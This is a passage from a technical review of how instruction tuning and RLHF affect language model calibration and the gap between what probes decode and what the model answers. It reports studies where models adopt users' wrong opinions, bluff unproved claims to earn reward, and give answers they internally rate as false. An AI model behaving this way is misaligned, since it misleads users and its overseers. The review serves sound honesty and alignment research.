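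*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures meaning-level confidence by drawing 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching is not enough. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct.

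Verbal confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I am 80% sure", and it is the only kind most users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its words, or the reverse. Similarly, the base model trained on classical Chinese had probabilities that separated real from invented events, but its expressions of doubt did not.

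Kadavath and colleagues also use P(True), the probability that the model answers "True" to a verification question like the one Gekhman and colleagues asked. P(True) is a token probability, but it concerns a judgment about an answer instead of the answer itself.

### RLHF as a lower temperature

Kadavath and colleagues studied Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters. When a question listed its options by letter, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of benchmarks. In a quick experiment, versions trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated.

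A single adjustment mostly repaired them. Sampling from a language model usually involves a temperature $T$, which divides every score before the softmax:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. At $T = 2.5$, the RLHF models were fairly well calibrated on all three benchmarks tested, so RLHF had roughly the same effect as multiplying all the scores by 2.5. Kadavath and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward, and warn that heavier training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

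OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the problem widely known. Its calibration curves showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training and overconfident afterward. Few developers have published such curves since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

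Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse calibration to instruction tuning rather than RLHF. They trained LLaMA 7B in stages and measured ECE on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Instruction tuning made calibration worse on all three, especially when another language model had written the training data. Calibration worsened less when they trained only a small set of added weights. RLHF then changed calibration little. Kadavath and colleagues had compared only base models with finished RLHF models, so their result does not directly contradict this one.

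### Six models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the most systematic recent comparison, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave MMLU questions to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D. They tested the tuned versions with both the base model's plain prompt and the chat template. In the chat format, they started the assistant's reply with "Answer:" so that the model would continue with a letter instead of a preamble.

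| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned (plain) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain) | ECE, tuned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

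On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat template added another 2.74 points of ECE. Most of the overconfidence therefore remained when the base and tuned models received the same prompt, so an unfamiliar format is not the main cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not run the base models with the chat template, so its effect on them is unknown.

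The effect ranged from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B. A model that put all its probability on its chosen option and was right 57% of the time would have an ECE of 43 points. The tuned Gemma 3 4B came close, at 38.4, so it must have put almost all its probability on its chosen option for nearly every question, whether or not that option was correct.

The paper describes both ECE and the Brier score as averages over all four options, but the published values are more consistent with scoring only the chosen option. In the chat format, the tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.42 and an accuracy of 58%. A model with that accuracy could not score above about 0.36 if all four options counted, whatever probabilities it assigned. This does not affect the comparison between base and tuned models, but it matters when comparing these figures with another paper's.

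#### Asking the model how sure it is

Calibration also worsened after tuning when models were asked explicitly about their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed each of the four options and asked how likely it was to be correct. With the plain prompt, the average ECE over the six models rose from 10 to 27 points for P(True). Verbal confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models, and its average ECE rose from 39 to 55 points for stated percentages and from 34 to 45 for phrases such as "somewhat high".

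These values are not comparable with the token-level ones. Three of the four proposed answers are always wrong, so a model that replied "90%" every time would have an ECE of 65 points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. The different scoring may partly explain why the two sets of results look so different.

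The tuned models were also more confident in the same answer to the same question when it appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's. P(True) rose by 15.8 points on average, and confidence measured from verbal phrases rose by 26.8. The researchers call this "ownership bias", although they had inserted all four options themselves, so the model had not chosen most of the answers in its turn. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8 to 22 points. A chat model's confidence score therefore depends partly on the layout of the prompt.

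### Which stage does the damage

The six pairs include only base and finished models, so they cannot show whether SFT or preference training caused the overconfidence. Studies that separate the two stages have reached conflicting conclusions.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that SFT is enough. They fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on dialogues from the Tülu 3 collection, and calibration on MMLU got worse. One remedy was to soften the training target. Instead of aiming for a probability of 1 for the example's next token, label smoothing uses the target

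$$q(t) = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[t = y] + \frac{\beta}{K},$$

where $y$ is the example's token, $K$ the size of the vocabulary and $\beta$ a small number. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the right token has a probability of about 0.9, and any higher value costs something. Training with this target reduced calibration error and hardly changed accuracy. It helped Llama 3 8B clearly but the 3B and 1B versions much less. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a large vocabulary and short activation vectors, which limits how concentrated a small model's predictions can become.

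They also offer a theoretical reason for the damage. Fine-tuning tends to make a network's features more redundant, and a theorem from earlier work sets an upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data that rises with this redundancy. A higher limit does not prove a larger error. The success of label smoothing is better evidence that the training target contributes to overconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite with meaning-level confidence. They compared the three checkpoints of the Zephyr 7B series and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

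#### Why imitation might preserve calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the training loss. Suppose a model gives its main answer 70% probability on a large set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the main answer on all those questions would lower the loss, so pretraining and SFT should find such a simple improvement if the model can learn it. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower the loss. They assume that training finds these adjustments, and give only partial theoretical support for that assumption.

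To learn the adjustment, the model has to change its probabilities from the first word of the reply, so its activations must already indicate how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is plausible for "Which country is Bokaro in?" but not for a mathematics problem that takes twenty lines of working. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly, and allows for poor calibration when they reason step by step.

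In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. On mathematics, they became underconfident when they reasoned first. On school problems, for example, the most common final answer among 50 responses was almost always right, but many of the responses gave a different answer. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

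Preference training does not push models towards calibration in the same way. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a calibrated model of their preferences would give A a probability of 70%. Xiao and colleagues describe how RLHF and DPO push models above that figure, sometimes towards choosing A every time. They call this "preference collapse" and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite evidence that reward models favour confident replies whether or not they are correct.

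#### Reconciling the results

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Nakkiran and colleagues report that the SFT model was better calibrated than the DPO model, which is compatible with SFT doing some damage. Their theory also covers only questions that resemble the training data, so it does not rule out the result of Huang and colleagues, who trained on dialogues and tested on examination questions. The two papers also measure different types of confidence, and a model could become overconfident about the letter A while the mix of meanings in its free-text answers stays reasonable.

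Further fine-tuning can also reverse the loss of calibration. Xiao and colleagues trained preference-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with correct answers, in one version adding a penalty for miscalibration. ECE fell from between 14.2% and 20.1% to between 2.4% and 6.5%. Imitation learning worsened calibration when Huang and colleagues used dialogues, but here it was the main part of the training that improved it. The match between training data and test seems to matter at least as much as the training stage. Similarly, the presence of similar tasks in the training data seemed to matter for Laubrock's results on truth and authorship.

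Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF did little harm to LLaMA 7B's calibration is harder to reconcile with the other results. They used one small model from 2023, and their RLHF may have been too light to add much to the effect of SFT. No study here covers models trained with long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where Kadavath and colleagues' warning about heavier training is most relevant.

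### What sharpening does to the gap

Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and post-training multiplies each score by 2.5. This is the reverse of the temperature correction for the RLHF models.

| Answer | Original score | Probability | Sharpened score | Probability | Chance of appearing in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 67% | 5 | 92% | nearly 100% → nearly 100% |
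| Second | 1 | 24% | 2.5 | 8% | 94% → 54% |
| Third | 0 | 9% | 0 | 0.6% | 61% → 6% |

The top choice is the same before and after sharpening. But if the right answer is ranked second, ten samples from the original model will usually include it, while ten from the sharpened model will miss it almost half the time.

The effect on the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy depends on how the researcher scores the answers. Imagine a set of questions with these scores, where the right answer is in first place on 60% of them and in second place on the other 40%. A probe identifies it every time, both before and after sharpening:

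| A question counts as right if | Original model | Sharpened model | Gap to the probe, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top choice is right | 60% | 60% | 40 → 40 |
| one random sample is right | 50% | 58% | 50 → 42 |
| any of ten samples is right | 98% | 82% | 2 → 18 |

The same change in the model leaves the gap unchanged, narrows it or widens it, depending on the method, although neither the order of the answers nor the information in the activations has changed. A fourth method is to let the probe pick one of ten samples and compare its pick with the model's top choice, much as Orgad and colleagues did with 30 samples. The probe can then be right only if the samples include the right answer. Its accuracy would fall from 98% to 82%, narrowing the gap from 38 to 22 points.

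Sharpening has a more complicated effect on longer answers, because the model sharpens each token's distribution separately. The greedy answer stays the same, since the most likely token at each step does not change. But the order of whole answers by probability can change, so sharpening can affect even a ranking measure such as the $K$ of Gekhman and colleagues.

Sharpening matters most for rare answers. With the probabilities above, an answer with a thousandth of the top answer's probability has about an even chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. After sharpening, that chance falls to about 1 in 34,000. The base versions of the models Gekhman and colleagues tested might therefore have produced some of the answers that the tuned versions never generated.

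Sharpening cannot explain everything, though. In Khalil and Mourad's study, it could explain why the correct area was more often missing from the tuned Gemma 3 27B's samples. But sharpening should mostly leave the most frequent answer unchanged, and the most frequent answer was also correct much less often after tuning. Sharpening also cannot explain the repair of negated statements in Laubrock's study, because multiplying all the log-odds by the same number doesn't change their ranking or $d'$. The average accuracy gain of 3.7 points in the six model pairs must also come from changed top choices.

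A researcher can separate the two effects by fitting a single temperature to the post-trained model on held-out questions, so that it is as well calibrated as the base model, and then repeating the sampling. Sharpening alone cannot explain any difference that remains.

Comparisons by Brier score or log loss need the same care. The probe's probabilities are often fairly well calibrated because training fits them to labelled data. If post-training makes the model's answers overconfident, the probe's advantage on these measures grows even when the probe and the model are each right on the same questions as before.

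### How much a stated base rate moves the answer

If sharpening were the whole story, a post-trained model's log-odds would be a magnified copy of the base model's. Laubrock's prompts stating that 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written offer a test. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer who accepts it should raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77.$$

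A shift of 2.77 nats multiplies the odds by 16. The base models underreacted to the base rate, with average shifts of only 0.18 to 1.40 nats, which multiply the odds by 1.2 to 4. Post-training turned this into an overreaction in five of the six models, whose average shifts were 3.67 to 10.93 nats, a factor of about 39 to 56,000. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, which stayed at 1.2 nats.

Part of this increase occurs because post-training magnifies the log-odds overall. Among texts of the same class, the log-odds had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.53 nats in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 nats after post-training. Laubrock therefore divided the shift by this spread. By that measure, the base rate's influence still increased in five families, but by much less. It was 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained ones.

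Both patterns also appear with a second wording of the prompt, which named the human share first. In OLMo 2, post-training increased the shift from 1.35 to 4.37 nats, but the shift hardly changed relative to the spread (2.5 and 2.4 standard deviations), which is what sharpening by a factor of about three would produce. In Gemma 3 4B, the shift grew from 0.16 to 5.61 nats and from 0.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, so the sentence about the base rate had more influence relative to the texts than before. The size of the shift also depends on the prompt. With the original wording, it was 10.65 nats in the post-trained Gemma, almost twice as large.

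Laubrock treats 2.77 nats as a reference point, not a norm, because an observer may have good reasons to discount a stated share. The comparison also assumes that the log-odds express the model's degree of belief. Still, the result is a reason not to compare accuracies between checkpoints on a single prompt, because one sentence can shift a post-trained model's log-odds by several nats.

### Entropy neurons

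Entropy neurons, a known mechanism inside the network, could have explained the sharpening. These units in the last feed-forward layer affect how spread out the model's predictions are but hardly affect their order. Each has a large output vector $w$ that points in a direction that the output matrix maps almost to zero. Most models rescale the activation to a standard size before computing the scores, so a large addition in that direction shrinks everything else and moves the scores closer together, much as a higher temperature does.

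Du and colleagues looked for these neurons in base and post-trained models. For each neuron they calculated

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w \cdot u_t}{\|w\|\,\|u_t\|}\right),$$

where $u_t$ is the output matrix's column for token $t$. A low value means that the neuron raises or lowers all tokens' scores about equally. From the quarter of neurons with the largest output vectors, they took the ten with the lowest values.

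The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, and the shared neurons had very similar weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence, and leave the search for another mechanism to future work. But this comparison used only the neurons' output weights. Changes in earlier layers could alter the neurons' input so that they fire less strongly after post-training, which would sharpen the predictions without any change in the neurons' own weights. Recording how strongly they fire in both models on the same prompts would test this.

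## Where assistant training can create a gap

Miscalibration changes how much probability an answer gets, but some training objectives reward a particular answer whether or not it is true. Suppose a user writes "I think Bokaro is in China", and raters prefer replies that agree. Preference training will then raise the probability of "Yes", although nothing in that objective removes the correct country from the activations. The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy should widen, or first appear, when the prompt states a wrong opinion, and should not change when the prompt states no opinion.

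Rewards for guessing and for sounding convincing lead to similar predictions, but the gap should appear on other prompts. The evidence for these predictions varies a good deal, and much of it comes from experiments on models that had already been through assistant training.

### Agreement with a stated opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt the user's view. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) summarises the main evidence that training encourages it. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy grows with model size and with RLHF. Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to human preference judgments that reward agreement. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning increases it and that fine-tuning on simple synthetic examples reduces it.

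Those studies measured replies, while Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the model components that produce them, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used four-option science questions from MMLU in two versions, one with only the question and one with an added sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For 32.8% of the questions that the model answered correctly even after the options were reordered, its answer flipped when the user suggested at least one of the three wrong options. The analysis used only the questions where the answer flipped.

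To find out which attention heads were responsible, they ran the prompt with the opinion and replaced one head's output at the last position with its output from the plain prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the correct letter minus the score of the user's letter. The head's effect is the share of the lost difference that the replacement restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

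An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it completely undid the opinion's influence. A control experiment swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion. The correct letter then changes for a legitimate reason, so any head that matters in this control helps to retrieve answers in general.

The heads fell into two groups. Opinion heads, in layers up to 16, had an effect when the user stated an opinion but little effect when only the letters changed. Answer-retrieval heads, in layers 17 and above, had an effect in both cases. Restoring the output of four opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

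Opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer more than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues moved a head's output into an unrelated trivia question, an opinion head raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head did. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, but only four were when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Reducing one form of sycophancy might therefore leave another in place.

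#### The base model and its instruct version

Chen and colleagues ran the same analysis on the Llama 3.1 8B base model to test whether post-training created these heads. In a plain document it is unclear who "I" would be, so they replaced the opinion with the statement "The answer is (B).", followed by the cue "The answer is (". They gave the instruct model the same wording but kept its chat template, so the two models' prompts still differed in layout.

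| | Opinion heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| In the top ten for both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of instruct effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base → instruct | 0.051 → 0.116 | 0.117 → 0.118 |

A slope of 1 means that differences in effect between heads are the same size in the base and instruct models. The slope for the answer-retrieval heads is almost exactly 1. For the early heads it is a third higher, and the ten strongest in the instruct model have more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Post-training amplified these early heads rather than creating them. If it had created them, the strongest heads in the instruct model would have had almost no effect in the base model, and the two models' top-ten lists would hardly overlap.

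The sharpening that post-training often causes cannot explain the effect, because it multiplies all score differences by the same factor, which cancels in the formula. Choosing the ten heads that are strongest in the instruct model favours that model somewhat, but this does not explain the effect either, because the retrieval heads were selected in a similar way and show no increase. The chat template is harder to rule out, since only the instruct model had it.

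Amplification is also consistent with how base models are trained. When ordinary text contains "The answer is (B)." and then begins the same sentence again, the letter usually repeats, so a base model that copies it is predicting well rather than deferring. Assistant training may have strengthened this habit from pretraining.

The comparison includes only questions on which both models adopted the user's wrong answer, so it does not measure how much more often the instruct model does so. It also does not measure the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained probes only on the outputs of single heads. When the prompt included a user's wrong opinion, the retrieval heads strongly encoded the user's answer, which was also the answer the model gave. Establishing a gap would require showing that a probe elsewhere in the network can still identify the correct option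 after the user has named a wrong one, and that probe accuracy exceeds answer accuracy by more in the instruct model than in the base model.

Tran trained a correctness probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. The score followed whichever answer the model kept, whether or not it was correct. This pattern did not hold on unseen questions for four other models, but it is reason enough to test sycophancy with a truth probe whose labels are fixed.

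### Rewards for claims that nobody checks

RLVR can have these problems too, even though a program does the checking, because some claims are much easier to check than others. A model can prove that a Python function is buggy by giving an input on which it fails, but no test can prove that a function is correct. If training rewards the answer "correct" whenever no test fails, it also rewards the model for calling a buggy function correct when the tests miss the bug.

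Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their main task consists of small logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a goal follows from them. Answering "derivable" earns a reward of at least $b$, even without a valid proof. Answering "underivable" earns $r$ if the model also correctly lists everything that does follow, and nothing if the list is wrong. When the goal does not follow, "derivable" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $r$ only with probability $p$, the model's success rate at writing the list.

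Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each puzzle and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ answers are bluffs. The group's expected average is $[kb + (n-k)pr]/n$, so the advantages over it are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b).$$

When a group contains both honest answers and bluffs, training favours honesty if $pr/b > 1$ and bluffing if $pr/b < 1$. With $b = 0.6$ and $p = 0.77$, a reward of $r = 0.62$ gives a ratio of 0.80. In runs with these values, the share of underivable puzzles that the model judged correctly fell to 0% within 60 steps. With $r = 0.83$, the ratio is 1.07, and the share was 94% to 96% after 100 steps.

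The full condition has two more parts. Puzzles whose goal is derivable also push the model towards "derivable", and some of that push carries over to the underivable ones because the two kinds of puzzle share a verdict. As a result, even runs slightly above the threshold dip at first. Training also improves the model's lists, which raises $p$ and counteracts this push. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered from an early fall and ended at 68% to 85%. In four control runs, the reward for "underivable" was a lottery with the same average reward at the start, so better lists did not increase it, and all four runs ended at 0% or 1%.

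#### What the probe still reads after the collapse

Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, where it classified 99% of held-out puzzles correctly. They then compared this frozen probe with probes refitted to the trained models. These are some of the final results:

| Reward and ratio $pr/b$ | Underivable puzzles judged correctly | Refitted probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUC |
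|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.92 |
| Checked, 0.80 (second run) | 0% | 97.5% | 64.2% | 0.98 |
| Lottery, 0.95 (second run) | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.99 |
| Checked, 0.95 (first run) | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 1.00 |
| Checked, 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.00 |

The collapsed models answered "derivable" to almost everything, so they were right on about half of a balanced set. A refitted probe was right on nearly all of it, a gap of about 48 points. The starting model was right on 99% of the underivable puzzles, so on these puzzles the gap first appeared during training. This is the clearest case in the literature covered here of a reward causing a model's answers to diverge from what a probe can read.

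The frozen probe's result is less reassuring. Its AUC stayed high because underivable puzzles still scored lower than derivable ones. But the underivable puzzles' scores had risen, and at the old threshold the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable in the collapsed models. The activations at this position had thus moved in the same direction as the answers. This is unsurprising at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict. In the starting model, truth and verdict almost always agreed, so a probe trained on that model's activations cannot distinguish the two.

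The 48-point gap in accuracy may also overstate the underlying difference, because much of it could come from a difference in threshold. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematical model of the collapse, training shifts the log-odds of all underivable puzzles by the same amount. This shift can turn every answer into "derivable" while leaving most of the ranking intact.

The starting model here was a 3-billion-parameter instruct model further fine-tuned on logic puzzles, not a base model. Rewarding unproved claims was also an experimental choice. When only valid proofs and lists were rewarded, the model stayed at least 90% honest throughout, so reinforcement learning by itself does not cause the collapse.

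### Saying "I don't know"

Scoring answers as right or wrong also creates a reason to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess that has any chance of being right pays better than admitting ignorance. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for wrong answers, answering pays only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

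Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school mathematics with a model that was right 70% of the time, for which the break-even penalty is 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the trained model answered "I don't know" on 1% to 3% of problems. At four times the penalty, it did so on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A reward can therefore create a gap in either direction, and always answering "I don't know" is no more honest than always guessing.

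Imitation can have a similar effect without any reward. If every question in the fine-tuning set has an answer, the model gets no examples of declining. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on factual questions and found that it became much worse at declining unanswerable ones. Probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. Probes trained before the fine-tuning also worked without retraining, which suggests that the fine-tuning had damaged the model's use of the representation but left the representation itself largely in place.

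The model that Shi and colleagues call the base model had already been trained as an assistant. Their experiment compares that model before and after specialised training, so it doesn't measure how the initial assistant training affected the gap.

Their attempt to repair the damage gives a second line of evidence. They reset the weights that mattered most for declining to answer, about a fifth of the total, to their earlier values and applied a correction to fit the rest. Over five test sets, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for detecting unanswerable questions rose from 52% to 73%. The difference between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions rose from 31 to 43 points. But resetting the same number of randomly chosen weights, with the same correction, raised these figures to 65% and 36 points. Much of the benefit came from undoing part of the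 training, regardless of which weights were reset.

F1 can also rise when a model refuses more questions of both kinds. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question has an F1 of 67%. On FalseQA, the set Shi and colleagues used for their probes, the repair raised F1 from 57% to 68%, while the difference between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions fell from 23 to 18 points. Assuming equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model went from refusing about 50% of the unanswerable and 26% of the answerable questions to refusing about 89% and 71%. Both pairs of rates correspond to a $d'$ between 0.6 and 0.7, so on this set the repair lowered the threshold for refusing but hardly improved the model's ability to refuse the right questions. On the other four sets, the difference in refusal rates increased.

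#### A large gap with no base model

In one reported experiment, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that Shi and colleagues started from, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The experiment did not include the base model, so the results do not establish whether assistant training created this gap, narrowed it or had no effect.

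The two percentages are also not directly comparable. Balanced accuracy averages performance on answerable and unanswerable questions, while the 24.4% covers only the unanswerable ones. The model also declined 27.4% of the answerable questions, so its refusals, treated as a classifier, have a balanced accuracy of 48.5%, slightly worse than chance. By that measure, the gap would be about 49 points.

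Both sides of that figure may be unreliable. The answerable questions came from existing quiz collections and the unanswerable ones were written for the purpose, so a probe could succeed by detecting a difference in style. Many of the unanswerable questions were subjective or hypothetical, and a thoughtful reply to such a question isn't a false claim to knowledge. On the same set of questions, the fine-tuned model that Shi and colleagues considered damaged still refused unanswerable questions 51 points more often than answerable ones. The two tests used closely related models, so such a large difference between their results probably comes from the prompts or the scoring.

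#### Refusing harmful requests

Declining to answer for lack of knowledge differs from refusing a harmful request, which developers train models to do directly. Post-training changes the refusal direction more than the truth direction, and Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction transfers only from the post-trained model to the base model. Refusal is therefore closer to a behavior that assistant training develops than to one it amplifies. A refusal contains no factual claim, so it adds to the gap only if the scorer counts it as a wrong answer.

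### Convincing answers and what the model rates as true

Preference training can also reward a reply for being convincing. A judge who cannot verify a claim has to rely on its tone and detail, so training will favour whatever persuades judges on those grounds. This resembles the unproved "derivable" in the logic puzzles, except that here a person rewards the unchecked claim. The gap should appear only on questions that judges could not check. On those, the post-trained model should make more confident or more favourable claims than its base model, while a probe recovers the same information from both.

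Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, whose title describes the outcome to expect. But a model that is itself wrong can also mislead people, so a rise in misleading replies is not enough to show a gap. Testing for one requires measuring what the model represents separately from what it tells the user, both before and after RLHF.

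Tran made this kind of comparison within a single instruction-tuned model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model answered trivia questions, and a simulated user then contradicted it and proposed a plausible wrong answer. After each turn, Tran measured P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. When the model abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, which leaves the average at 0.15 or below. The model gave the user's answer but, when asked, rated it as probably false.

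P(True) barely moved when the user used the same phrases to propose the correct answer, so the contradiction alone does not explain the fall. This is better evidence that the model's claims differ from its assessments than a low score from a correctness probe would be. But it compares two outputs of the same model, and Tran had no base model for comparison. Running the same conversations, rewritten as plain text, on the Qwen base model would show whether it too adopts answers that it rates as false.

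### Why truthfulness scores can rise at the same time

Du and colleagues note that developers also use post-training to make models more truthful, and some results show that it does. Instruction tuning raised Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA, and SFT corrected judgments of negated statements in Laubrock's experiments, but neither result is evidence that RLHF makes models more truthful.

The gains on TruthfulQA and the negated statements are compatible with the pressures described above because those tests include no opinion for the model to agree with. In Llama, post-training strengthened the opinion heads but left answer retrieval the same, so a test without opinions could have missed the change entirely.

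An invented example shows what this does to an average. Suppose that 90% of a test consists of neutral questions and 10% states a wrong opinion, and that a probe scores 85% on both before and after training:

| Prompts | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Gap to the probe, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (90%) | 60% | 75% | 25 → 10 |
| With a wrong opinion (10%) | 50% | 30% | 35 → 55 |
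| All | 59% | 70.5% | 26 → 14.5 |

Overall, the score rises by 11.5 points and the gap narrows, but the gap on prompts with an opinion grows by 20 points. A researcher who looked only at the last row would conclude that post-training had brought the answers closer to what the model represents. This is true for most prompts, but not for those with an opinion, where users most need a correction.

The details of the reward can also decide whether the same kind of training makes answers better or worse. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to judge Python functions, half of them correct and half with a single error. They changed only the payment for a valid counterexample. After 100 steps the results were:

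| Ratio $pr/b$ | Buggy functions judged correctly | Correct functions judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 69% |

At a ratio of 2, the model found more of the bugs and did about as well on correct functions as before, although the 3.5-point gain in the average could be due to chance. At 0.95, it called every function correct. At a ratio of 3, which rewarded counterexamples too heavily, it called more than half of the correct functions buggy. Each row is a single run, but a second coding model showed a similar pattern.

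Knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to predict what happens to the gap. The same algorithm, applied to the same model and the same functions, produced either a slight improvement or a complete collapse depending on one number in the reward. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their rewards in enough detail for outsiders to predict the outcome, so the gap has to be measured separately on neutral prompts and on prompts where a false answer would have been rewarded.

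## What each pattern of results would rule out

Rewards for agreeing, guessing or persuading act only during post-training, so they cannot have caused a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy that a base model already has. Results from base models can therefore rule out some explanations of the gap. They rule out fewer than one might expect, partly because the phrase "pretraining-only gap" can refer to two different findings:

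- **A gap in a model that has had only pretraining.** The researcher measures the base model and stops there. An example is Pythia 6.9B early in pretraining, when *Learning to Read Out* found a probe for subject number near its ceiling and the model's answers still at chance.
- **A gap that disappears after post-training.** The researcher measures both checkpoints and finds a gap only in the base model, as with negated statements in Apertus.

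If the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy disappears after post-training, there is no gap left to explain in the post-trained model on those items. A gap in the base model alone doesn't show how post-training changed it. In the authorship task, for instance, the base models had a large gap and post-training widened it.

### Seven explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Base model | Post-trained model |
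|---|---|---|
| Reward for pleasing or guessing | No gap from this cause | Gap on prompts where a false answer would have earned a reward |
| Deliberate withholding, learned in post-training | No gap from this cause | Gap on subjects or in situations where concealment paid, good answers elsewhere |
| Imitation of human error | Gap on popular misconceptions | Smaller gap if the example dialogues correct the misconceptions |
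| Misunderstanding of the task | Gap that shrinks with solved examples or a clearer prompt | Little or no gap if the training covered this type of question |
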